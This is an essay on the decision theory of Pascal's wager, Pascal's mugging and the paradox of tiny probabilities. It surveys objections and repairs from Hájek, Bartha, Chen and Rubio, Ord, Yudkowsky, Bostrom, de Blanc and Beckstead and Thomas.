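Many versions of the wager change the value of refusing a God who exists from 0 to −∞, to represent eternal torment. Some scholars think Pascal had this in mind, but Hájek doubts it because Pascal wrote that God's justice towards the damned is "less vast" than his mercy towards the saved.

If the decision table includes hell, refusing to obey has an expected utility of −∞ for anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability. The punishment would be reason enough to obey even without the reward, since losing 10 for certain by obeying is better than any chance of an infinite loss. By Nozick's baseline test, a god who rewards believers and punishes nobody is making an offer, while one who also damns everyone else is making a threat, assuming he would have damned nobody if he had demanded nothing.

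Adding an infinite punishment was supposed to strengthen the case for wagering, but it makes a believer's expected utility undefined. She may lose her faith before she dies, so she has some chance of heaven and some chance of hell, which gives her an expected utility of ∞ − ∞.

### Giving God no chance, or almost none

An atheist can refuse the first premise by giving God's existence zero probability. The usual reply is that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions, because someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever evidence turns up. This principle, called regularity, would require most atheists to give God some chance of existing, but not those who think the idea of God is contradictory.

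Graham Oppy suggested in 1990 that g, the chance of the reward, might be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Some number systems contain such numbers, along with infinite numbers, such as ω (omega), that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If the reward is worth ω and g is 1/ω, the expected gain is 1. Since a religious life means giving up 10, Oppy's doubter should refuse the wager.

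An infinitesimal probability g undermines the wager only if it is small enough. If g is 1/√ω and the reward is ω, the expected gain is √ω, which is still infinite. Hájek thinks Pascal saw the difficulty with infinitesimal probabilities, because Pascal set aside cases with "an infinity of chances of loss". But Pascal gave no argument that a rational person could not be in such a case.

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) describe a man called Blaise who has a ticket to salvation that he would not sell at any price. He then sees so much evidence against the ticket that he would sell it, though he still wouldn't give it away. If he values salvation as much as before, his credence that the ticket is genuine must have become infinitesimal. These preferences make sense, but it is hard to see what evidence could produce them. Ordinary evidence makes a claim less likely by some finite factor,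 and no finite factor can turn a chance of one in a thousand into an infinitesimal. Hájek mentions a better route to infinitesimal credence, which starts from the infinitely many possible gods with different demands. A person with no reason to favour any of them might spread her credence evenly, which would leave each with an infinitesimal share.

### Rival gods

Pascal's table has one column for God, but several religions promise eternal happiness, and some promise it only to their own followers. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps most people who have considered the wager think this many-gods objection is decisive.

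The objection makes the sign of p − q uncertain. Obeying Pascal's God lowers the chance of missing an infinite reward if he exists. Obedience doesn't affect that chance if the true god forgives everyone, as Nicholas Rescher suggested he might, or has already chosen whom to save, a possibility J. L. Mackie raised. It raises the chance if the true god favours a rival church or prefers atheists. If missing the reward is an infinite harm, even a slightly negative p − q is an overwhelming reason to refuse.

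One defence, from Jeff Jordan, is that all the serious candidates reward some form of religious belief, so it is still better to be religious than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* answers that an infinite reward need not come from a god. It might come from a machine that gave everyone endless pleasure whatever they believed. The second answer is Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober went further, describing a universe in which atheists go to heaven and believers to hell whether or not God exists.

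Hardly anyone believes in such possibilities, and Chen and Rubio propose "Silly Theism" as the technical name for religions of this kind. But Pascal's third argument was supposed to work for any positive chance, however small, so a defender has to say that a perverse god is less likely than a god who rewards belief, not just that he is very unlikely. That may well be true, since millions of people have reported experiences of a god who rewards belief and nobody worships a perverse one. But this defence relies on evidence, and the third argument was meant to work without it.

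### Belief adopted for gain

William James thought God might take particular pleasure in denying the reward to people who believed out of self-interest. Pascal's method offers a partial answer, because it is meant to end in sincere faith. A person may start going to church to get into heaven and come to love God for other reasons, much as someone may take up running to lose weight and end up enjoying it.

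Some gods might still object to how the faith began. If such a god merely withholds the reward, g is lower, but any positive g is enough. The objection is more serious if he gives the reward to honest doubters instead. Chen and Rubio mention a rationalist god who makes things go badly for anyone who adopts a belief for practical reasons. He is one more rival, and the wagerer has to compare his probability with that of a god who accepts calculating converts. (Whether anyone can owe worship to a being because of its power is a different question.)

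### Half of infinity

The objections so far concern Pascal's premises. Richard Jeffrey in 1983 and Antony Duff in 1986 noticed a flaw in the reasoning itself, which Hájek developed. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is

½ × ∞ + ½ × 0 = ∞

Someone who wagers for God only if a die lands on six, or only if her lottery ticket wins, has the same infinite expected utility as someone who wagers outright. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies. Under Pascal's premises, people should choose an option with the highest expected utility, and these plans all tie with wagering outright.

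Pascal's reasoning gives infinite expected utility to any action that leaves some chance of becoming a believer, with or without a coin toss. A person who plans to take up religion next year will probably live that long and may keep to the plan, so waiting is as good as starting today. Hájek points out that someone who goes for a beer instead of thinking about the wager also has some chance of becoming a believer, as does someone who practises devil worship. Everything a rational person could do would then have the same infinite expected utility, and there would be no basis in decision theory for choosing one action over another.

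Pascal's third argument works for any positive chance that God exists, because any positive chance multiplied by ∞ is ∞. For the same reason, a small chance of becoming a believer has the same expected value as a large one. If hell is infinitely bad, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has no defined expected value, because it combines a chance of ∞ with a chance of −∞.

George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the act with the highest chance of the prize. Almost everyone would agree that a 99% chance of heaven is better than a 1% chance. But Hájek replies that Pascal never stated this principle, so his argument as it stands is invalid. Adding the principle also leaves a deeper problem, because if every chance of heaven has a utility of ∞, all those chances count as equally good. This contradicts one of the axioms from which the rule of maximising expected utility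 follows, which is that people should prefer a better chance of a better prize.

### Infinities that can be halved

Several philosophers have tried to represent the value of heaven so that a 50% chance of it is worth less than certainty. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, does this without using infinite numbers in the final calculation. He compares three outcomes at a time. Heaven is infinitely better than a comfortable life, relative to some worse outcome, if you would give up the comfortable life for a gamble between heaven and the worse outcome, however small the chance of heaven.

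Bartha then measures everything against the best outcome available. In Pascal's table, heaven scores 1 and every earthly life scores 0. If g is the probability that God exists, wagering outright scores g, tossing a coin to decide scores g/2, and refusing scores 0. The tie between wagering outright and tossing a coin disappears, and people should wager outright. Bartha keeps the usual axioms except continuity, which would make a small enough chance of heaven worth no more than a given earthly good.

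Bartha's method can also handle hell, which he makes the zero point of the scale. If heaven and earthly life are both infinitely better than hell, he suggests scoring each as 1. Wagering then scores 1 and refusing scores 1 − g, where g is the probability that God exists, so the undefined ∞ − ∞ never appears.

Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as all the ordinary ones, and can be added, multiplied and compared in the usual way. For example, three gambles might each pay an infinite reward if a coin lands heads, while on tails the first pays 10,000, the second pays nothing and the third loses 10,000. If the infinite reward is worth ∞, all three gambles have the same expected utility. If it is worth ω, an infinite surreal number, their expected utilities are 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000,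 which ranks them in the sensible order. Chen and Rubio also prove that surreal utilities can represent preferences that satisfy suitably modified axioms, at least when the number of options is finite.

Hájek had considered the surreal numbers himself and thought they would not satisfy Pascal, for whom heaven was the best thing possible. If heaven is worth ω, then ω + 1 is more, and ω² exceeds ω by the same factor as ω exceeds 1. Hájek concluded that any version of the wager faces a dilemma: either nothing can be added to the value of heaven, and deciding by coin toss is as good as wagering outright, or wagering outright is better, and heaven is far from the best possible reward.

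Chen and Rubio reply that a larger number doesn't imply a better reward. Utilities only record how someone ranks the available options, and scaling them all up wouldn't change the ranking. The existence of ω² doesn't show that something is better than heaven, just as the existence of the number 101 doesn't show that an exam marked out of 100 has a better mark. They also doubt that heaven with an apple must be exactly as good as heaven without one. Their reply seems right for anyone deciding whether to wager, but Hájek's dilemma is still a problem for the claim that Pascal had this in mind.

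In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) gives the infinite numbers a more concrete meaning by treating an endless life as a sum. He uses the hyperreals, another system with infinite and infinitesimal numbers. One unit of happiness a year for ever is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which he values at ω. Two units a year for ever are worth 2ω, and a life that misses the first year's unit is worth ω − 1. A chance p of a reward worth kω is worth pkω, so a one-in-a-million chance of heaven is worth a millionth as much as heaven. Ord argues that Hájek's tie comes from using too coarse a number system, not from the nature of infinite value.

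Ord describes two limits of the method. First, it applies to goods made up of finite parts, such as an endless series of happy days, but gives no way to value a single, indivisible good of infinite worth. Pascal's promise of "an infinity of infinitely happy life" may include such a good. Second, some sums depend on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the hyperreals. This doesn't affect an afterlife of steady bliss, but one that alternated between ever greater joys and ever greater torments might come out infinitely good or infinitely bad, depending on that choice.

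Ord also accepts that his theory is fanatical, meaning that any ordinary chance of an infinite reward, however small, is worth more than any finite good. His best guess is that the remedy lies in limits on how much morality can demand of people. Such limits would not help with Pascal's wager, because it appeals to self-interest. The repairs therefore restore Pascal's conclusion, including the fanaticism that many people find hard to accept.

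### Choosing between two gods

Suppose someone gives god A a 2% chance of existing and god B a 1% chance, and is sure that at most one of them exists. Each god would give a reward of ω to his own followers only, and following either one lowers the person's utility by 10. In the last column of the table, each god would also send everyone who doesn't follow him to a hell with a value of −ω.

| Choice | Heaven only | Heaven and hell |
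|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 0.02ω − 10 | 0.01ω − 10 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0.015ω − 10 | −10 |
| Follow B | 0.01ω − 10 | −0.01ω − 10 |
| Follow neither | 0 | −0.03ω |

Following A is the best choice in both columns. Bartha reaches the same conclusion, since under his method people should choose the likelier god when the rewards are equal. So a wagerer can still choose between gods despite the many-gods objection. The objection also gives her no excuse to follow neither god, because that option comes last in both columns.

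The ranking changes if B promises more. If B's reward is 3ω, following him is worth 0.03ω − 10, which under Ord's arithmetic is more than following A is worth, even though B is only half as likely to exist. If B's reward is ω², following him is worth more than following A at any ordinary probability. The founder of a new religion could then make following it worth more than following an established religion by promising a higher order of infinity.

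Bartha suggests a way to stop the bidding. He thinks it is reasonable not to risk an ordinary heaven for a better one if losing would mean a mere earthly life. Someone who agrees will treat all infinitely good rewards as equal and follow A whatever B promises. Bartha does not claim that rationality requires this attitude, and someone who follows Ord's arithmetic will reject it. The two repairs give the same result for the coin toss but can lead to following different gods.

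The more probable god can also be the worse bet if he is hard to please. In an example from Chen and Rubio, a person thinks there is a 60% chance that Zeus exists and a 40% chance that Athena does. Each god offers good followers a heaven worth ω² and bad followers a lesser one worth ω. The person thinks there is a 10% chance that Zeus exists and she would serve him well, compared with 30% for Athena. She should follow Athena, because the largest term in her expected reward is 0.3ω² if she follows Athena and 0.1ω² if she follows Zeus. This is the problem of assurance again, because the value of obeying depends on the chance that obedience will earn the reward, not just the chance that the god exists.

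Suppose the first column also includes a god who rewards only people who follow neither A nor B. If he has a 3% chance, refusing is worth 0.03ω, which is more than following A. At exactly 2%, the infinite parts of the two values are equal, and refusing is still better because following A brings a loss of 10. At 1.999%, following A is infinitely better. No finite loss can outweigh that difference of a thousandth of a percentage point, and few people could claim to know their own credences that precisely.

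The chance that no god exists doesn't affect the ranking as long as some infinite reward is possible. In Chen and Rubio's main example, Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else.

| | Zeus | Athena | Apollo | No god | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of credences | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Follow Zeus |
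| Second set of credences | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Be an atheist |

Chen and Rubio describe the second set as favouring atheism, but atheism comes out best because Apollo is now more likely than Zeus. The 50% chance of no god doesn't affect the ranking, since it adds the same finite amount to every option. If the chances of Apollo and Zeus were swapped, someone who was 50% sure that there was no god should still follow Zeus.

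All these results depend on the credences a person starts with, and neither Ord's theory nor the surreal numbers explain why A should have a 2% chance and B only 1%. A person would have to get those figures from scripture, history, religious experience and philosophical argument, which is where people looked for them before Pascal.

### What the wager supports

Pascal's conclusion follows from his premises once the arithmetic is repaired. Someone who values heaven infinitely, thinks there is a real chance that Pascal's God exists and sees no other route to an infinite reward has a prudential reason to live as a believer, whatever they must give up in this life. The wager does not provide evidence that God exists or make worship a moral duty.

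Each premise can be doubted, but most people who are unsure about God can accept that the probability he exists is above zero. The infinite value of heaven is more doubtful. Bartha observes that calling heaven infinitely valuable already implies that you would give up any earthly good for the smallest chance of it. Pascal cannot prove that heaven has this value to people who would refuse that trade, and for people who would accept it, he has only described their preferences. Anyone who thinks utility has an upper limit will also reject the premise, and the case for wagering then depends on how likely God is to exist.

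The table is the weakest premise because it fails even for people who share Pascal's preferences. Pascal gave God a single column, which assumes that no other way of life has any chance of an infinite reward. Hardly anyone who gives that God a positive chance of existing can justify giving every rival no chance at all. Once the rivals are included, the compliance condition depends on whether obedience raises or lowers the overall chance of the reward. A believer who has good evidence for her own religion can still use the wager to answer complaints about what she gives up for it. But someone without such evidence doesn't know which way to bet, and a larger reward wouldn't help him decide.

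## Pascal's mugging: a finite but enormous stake

Much of the trouble with Pascal's wager comes from its infinite stake, but a similar argument works with a stake that is finite but enormous. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a stranger asks for a small sum of money and claims that something of vast but finite value depends on his getting it. His victim is almost certain he is lying, but if she maximises expected utility, it seems she should pay, because he can always name a stake large enough to outweigh her doubts.

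### Yudkowsky's threat

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the blog post that gave the problem its name, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is paid. The stranger is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the far larger world in which it runs.

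The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

Yudkowsky asked how unlikely the stranger's story would be under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the probability. A program for the stranger's world would have to describe its physics, the stranger and his motives, so K is large. But a very short program can calculate 3↑↑↑↑3, so raising the number of victims from a million to 3↑↑↑↑3 hardly makes the story more complex.

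A follow-up post, *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), gives figures for how complex a story must be before it is improbable enough to ignore. For a stake of a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), the story must take more than 332 bits to describe, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For a stake of a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), it must take more than a googol bits. That is at least a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no story a stranger could tell is that complex.

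Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. A person can dismiss the stranger as a fraud, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would let these tiny probabilities override everything else.

### Bostrom's offer

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short philosophical dialogue, a mugger demands Blaise Pascal's wallet and then realises he has forgotten his gun. He promises instead that if Pascal hands over the wallet, which holds 10 livres, he will come back the next day with twice as much. He raises the offer to ten times as much, and then to 2,000 times. Pascal keeps his wallet. He thinks there might be 1 chance in 1,000 of seeing 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of seeing 20,000, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

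The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). Only now does the mugger name the reward, which is 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and he considers a thousand happy days a thousand times as good as one. His expected gain from accepting is therefore

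(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. In the compliance condition, H is 1,000 quadrillion days, p − q is 1 in 10 quadrillion and c is one day.

The mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite", so several objections to the wager no longer apply. The calculation doesn't require subtracting infinity from infinity or choosing a number system for measuring heaven. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay has an expected value of 49.5 days, half the value of paying outright, so the two options no longer tie. The reward only has to be large enough, not the best thing possible. The many-gods objection still applies, since some other being might reward people who refuse.

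Yudkowsky considers Bostrom's stake too small to show the real problem. He would put the probability that a random person has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, and at those odds a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days is worth less than the wallet. But the mugger can name a larger number, so a good reply has to explain why no number would be large enough.

### Refusing threats and refusing offers

By Nozick's baseline test, Yudkowsky's stranger is making a threat, because if he is refused, he will kill people he would have left alone had he demanded nothing. Once Bostrom's mugger gives up on using a gun, he is only making an offer, because Pascal can refuse and keep his wallet.

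A policy of refusing threats may therefore work against the first but not the second. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post pointed out that paying such muggers encourages other people to manipulate you in the same way. A reputation for refusing might deter frauds, and might even deter a being with real powers if he only wants five dollars.

But a policy of refusing would have to be extremely effective. Suppose Bostrom's mugger threatened 1,000 quadrillion days of misery, each as bad as a happy day is good, and Pascal gave the threat the same credence as the promise. He would lose the equivalent of 100 happy days on average each time he refused and one each time he paid, so by the break-even rule for ransoms, refusing would have to prevent more than 99% of these threats. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, it would have to prevent all but an unimaginably small fraction. The commenter replied that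 paying frauds would also interfere with responding to a real threat, so there is an equally large stake in refusing.

The policy does not help against Bostrom's mugger, because Pascal, by his own figures, gives up 99 expected days each time he refuses. In Yudkowsky's 2013 version, the stranger also makes an offer, promising to save people rather than threatening to kill them.

### The mugger who comes back

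Pascal's way of reasoning makes him easy to exploit. The mugger can return the next night, and anyone who hears what happened can try the same trick. Pascal should trust the mugger less when the promised happy days fail to arrive, but if his credence falls by a factor of a million, the mugger can multiply the promise by a million. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) points out that the mugger doesn't have to be there. He could make a standing offer of bliss to anyone who sends him 1,000 livres, or people could imagine that the next person they meet is secretly making such an offer.

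This doesn't prove that Pascal is making a mistake by his own standards. If he pays 1,000 independent muggers, he loses 1,000 days' worth of money and has about 1 chance in 10 trillion of getting anything back, but his expected gain is still 99,000 days.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post cited a 1999 proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that is harder for Pascal to accept. McGee proved that someone with unbounded utility who gives some probability to infinitely many possible states of the world is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person would accept one by one but that together lose whatever happens. Pascal could not defend those bets by their expected value, because he would be certain to lose.

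### The leverage penalty

The mugging works only if Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise falls more slowly than the promised reward grows. The table shows three invented rules for his credence in a promise of x happy days, assuming his wallet is worth one happy day to him.

| Credence in the promise | Expected reward in days | When Pascal should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10¹⁶, whatever x is | x/10¹⁶ | When x is above 10¹⁶ |
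| 1/(10⁶ × √x) | √x/10⁶ | When x is above 10¹² |
| 1/(10⁶ × x) | 1/10⁶ | Never |

As the mugger promises more, Pascal can keep refusing only if his credence that the mugger will deliver falls at least in proportion to the size of the promise. Someone who defends refusing needs a reason to think that his credence should fall that fast.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a solution in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. He thought that whether a great many people suffer should have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky's explanation is that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, only a handful of them can have sole control over the fate of the rest. The chance that a given person is one of them is therefore roughly the size of that handful divided by 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. For a stake of N lives, it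 multiplies the starting probability by about 1/N.

This reason doesn't depend on wanting to keep the five dollars. Someone who buys a lottery ticket should likewise be more doubtful of winning if a billion people have entered than if a hundred have. But the argument depends on the number of people, and another commenter pointed out that the mugger could instead threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. The victim already knows that she isn't a pig, so the number of pigs doesn't show that her position is unusual. The penalty doesn't apply to Bostrom's offer either, because all the happy days go to Pascal.

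*Pascal's Muggle* suggests a broader version that counts events instead of people, since only a few events can be uniquely decisive for N others. This would cover both pigs and happy days. But Pascal would have to treat his choice as a random draw from all the events in the universe, which is harder to justify than treating himself as one person among many.

Even where the leverage penalty applies, a factor of 1/N is too weak on its own. A 1/N chance of saving N lives is worth one expected life, which is a bargain at five dollars, and Yudkowsky imagines a victim who haggles the price down to a penny. Infinitely many such stories would also add up to an infinite total. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the earlier complexity penalty. Each story then contributes about 2⁻ᴷ × (1/N) × N = 2⁻ᴷ expected lives, and these amounts shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

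The penalty also makes some truths almost impossible to learn. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky and appears in the gap, seated at a keyboard. A victim who initially gave his story a one-in-a-googolplex chance would still need evidence a googolplex times likelier if the story is true than if it is false, which is more evidence than a human brain could take in over a lifetime. A physicist who reasoned this way would have to reject a simple, well-confirmed equation if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

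Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the victim can pay without believing the stranger. If the hole in the sky raises her credence a billionfold, from 1/N to a billion/N, paying saves a billion expected lives whatever N is, so her decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. He still finds it odd that she would pay while almost certain that the stranger is lying. In her place, he would question whether 1/N was the right starting point, even though this breaks the usual rules for updating probabilities. He calls the proposal recent and weak, and leaves the problem open.

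### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue. Their Pascal won't state a credence until he has heard the reward, because the mugger could always name a reward large enough to outweigh a credence fixed in advance. The mugger then asks for a general rule, and Pascal answers that his credence in a promise of x days is 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day.

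The mugger then introduces his boss, who claims that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ other muggers are silently promising the same. Pascal puts the chance that they are serious at 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, but the expected reward is now infinite and stays infinite when divided by 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal changes his rule so that credence falls in proportion to 2ˣ instead of x. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for the new rule is that it lets him keep his wallet. A more extravagant story would force him to change it again.

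Hiller and Hasan's own solution resembles the many-gods objection. Suppose Pascal refuses, and someone else in the alley gives him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. Both this and the mugger's story are very unlikely. If every far-fetched reward for paying has an equally large and equally likely counterpart for refusing, p − q is zero and Pascal should keep his wallet. His credence doesn't need to fall as the promise grows, as long as the counterpart stays equally large and likely.

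They do not think people should ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car for fun has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions, and a smaller chance of making it better. These chances don't cancel out, so the risk counts. In their view, the mugger cheats by drawing attention to a remote possibility on one side of the choice and leaving out its counterparts.

Yudkowsky had already rejected this reply, because he saw no reason why the two sides should balance exactly. With Bostrom's figures, Pascal should pay if paying rather than refusing raises the probability of the reward by more than 1 in 10¹⁸. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a far smaller difference would be enough. The mugger's words are evidence, and Yudkowsky argues that they must favour one possibility at least slightly over its opposite.

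Hiller and Hasan accept that some of these possibilities may be objectively likelier than others, but answer that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than the other. This is a good argument for ignoring rewards that nobody has promised. One of Yudkowsky's commenters gave the example of typing "QWERTYUIOP", which might conceivably save or destroy a vast number of lives. The argument is less convincing once a mugger has made a specific promise. Having no reason to favour either side is also different from knowing that they are equal. If Pascal cannot tell whether p − q is above or below zero, he cannot use expected utility to decide whether to hand over his wallet.

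### Why would he need the wallet?

The mugger's request may itself be evidence against him. Hiller and Hasan apply Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the request = odds before × (chance of the request if he has the powers) / (chance of the request if he doesn't)

A being who could grant quadrillions of happy days would be unlikely to bother with 10 livres, whereas people without such powers often try to get hold of wallets. The offer is therefore much less likely if the mugger has these powers than if he doesn't, so hearing it should make Pascal more doubtful than he was before. Bostrom's mugger claims instead that his word must count at least a little in his favour.

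People reason this way about any offer that seems too good to be true, so the reply isn't just an excuse for keeping the wallet. But it doesn't lower credence fast enough. Suppose Pascal starts with a credence of 1 in 10¹⁶ and thinks a fraud is 1,000 times more likely than a genuine wizard to ask for his wallet. His credence falls to 1 in 10¹⁹, and the expected reward drops from 100 days to a tenth of a day. The mugger can restore it by promising 1,000 times as much. To keep Pascal safe, the chance that a genuine wizard would ask for a wallet would have to keep shrinking in proportion to the promise. It is hard to see why a being who can grant 10³⁰ days should be 1,000 times less likely to want a wallet than one who can grant 10²⁷.

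The suspicion of fraud also makes it less likely that the mugger has any powers, but if he does have them, he still seems more likely to reward Pascal for paying than for refusing, so the suspicion doesn't settle whether p − q is positive. One of Yudkowsky's commenters observed that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another answered that this may not be true of a being from outside the Matrix. Of the three replies, only the leverage penalty gives a reason for credence to fall at the required rate, and it fits Yudkowsky's threat against other people better than Bostrom's promise to Pascal.

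### Expected utilities that never settle

Someone who has never met a mugger can still imagine such stories, and they may make it impossible to calculate the expected utility of anything. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has observed. If the agent does k, each hypothesis f predicts a result f(k). The expected utility of doing k is the sum over all hypotheses:

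**EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))**

Here p(f) is the probability of the hypothesis and U is the utility of the result. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, this sum does not converge, meaning that the total never settles on a fixed value as terms are added.

The proof treats the hypotheses as a numbered list of computer programs and assumes that some computable rule gives a minimum probability for each one. As n grows, the largest output among the first n programs repeatedly overtakes every computable function, including the one that describes how fast the minimum probabilities shrink. So however far down the list the agent goes, it will find more hypotheses whose utility is large enough to make up for their improbability. The expected utility is then a sum with infinitely many terms of size at least 1, so it cannot converge.

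Expected utility is undefined for every action whose result the agent hasn't already observed, including refusing the mugger, so the agent can't rank refusing against paying. The leverage penalty would avoid this problem by violating the assumption about minimum probabilities. It makes a hypothesis less probable the more people it contains, and no computable rule can limit that number in advance for every program.

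De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that choose a policy for a long series of interactions. If their utility has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc admits that this assumption is questionable, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

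The paper lists four ways to avoid this problem. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, though its expected utilities might still fail to converge. It could have a utility function that no program can compute, or rule out some of the computable hypotheses. It could also put a limit on utility, which may be the simplest option.

### A mugging without magic

The mugger's powers are so hard to believe that many people feel entitled to ignore him. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) replaces them with things that could happen. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes the local ale also develops vaccines, and that it is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys the stranger a pint, the brewery will stay open and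 finish a vaccine in time.

Pascal gives the claim about the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. If it is true, he gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, so the overall chance is one in a quadrillion. The stake comes from published estimates of humanity's future. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about ten quadrillion people could still live. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation.

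Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and puts the chance at 99%. The pint is then worth a tenth of a life, and Pascal buys the drink. (Balfour's mugger takes a life to be about 20,000 days and calls a tenth of it 200 days, but it is 2,000.)

As Pascal leaves, the mugger warns him that from now on he will be mugged "every waking moment" by the future of humanity, because any action might slightly change the chance of extinction. If Pascal drives to one shop rather than another, he may crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood, and he hopes that such possibilities cancel out. The mugger answers that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that even the smallest difference is enough to decide what Pascal should do. With ten quadrillion lives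 at stake, a difference of one in ten quadrillion in the chance of extinction is worth one life.

The earlier replies don't help Pascal much here. Nobody is asking for his money when he chooses a shop, so he has no reason to suspect fraud. The leverage penalty is also easy to overcome at this scale. Yudkowsky applied it to a far larger future, in which the equivalent of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life depends on the people who have lived on Earth so far. The starting probability of being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks that looking around a room provides more.

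A better defence is symmetry, the idea that risks in opposite directions cancel out. Hiller and Hasan believe that at least some of Balfour's risks do, and they reject his conclusion. But they accept that a small risk counts when the evidence points in one direction, as they think it does with emissions from driving. An expected utility maximiser who accepts Balfour's estimate of the future would have to look for such evidence before every trip to the shops, and a difference in risk far too small to notice would outweigh the price and quality of the groceries.

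## The deathbed tickets: the cost of ignoring tiny probabilities

One answer to Pascal's mugger is to ignore any chance as small as the one he offers. But a person then has to decide which chances are too small to count. This is hard because a series of trades, each of which looks worth making, can turn a certain benefit into almost no chance of any benefit.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed. There is no afterlife, but God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 99.8%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. She makes 50,000 trades within an hour and dies that night.

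| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

If she values every year equally and maximises expected utility, she should accept every trade, since each one multiplies her expected years of life by 9.99. But her final chance is about 500,000 times smaller than the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gives the mugger in Bostrom's story.

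Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles has one of three unwelcome features. It may be fanatical (they say "reckless"), so that any certain good is worth giving up for a chance of a large enough one, however tiny the chance. It may be timid, so that at some point a slight drop in the chance of a prize outweighs any increase in its size. Or it may violate transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

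If a ranking is not timid, then a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight drop in its chance. If the prize grows enough at each step, a finite number of slight drops leads from certainty to any chance above zero, with each gamble better than the one before. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the original certain prize, so the ranking is fanatical. The proof does not depend on the prize being years of life or on the factor of ten.

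Punishments raise the same problem. Someone who is fanatical about suffering will accept many years of it for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a long enough punishment, so even a threat she hardly believes can get her to make a terrible sacrifice.

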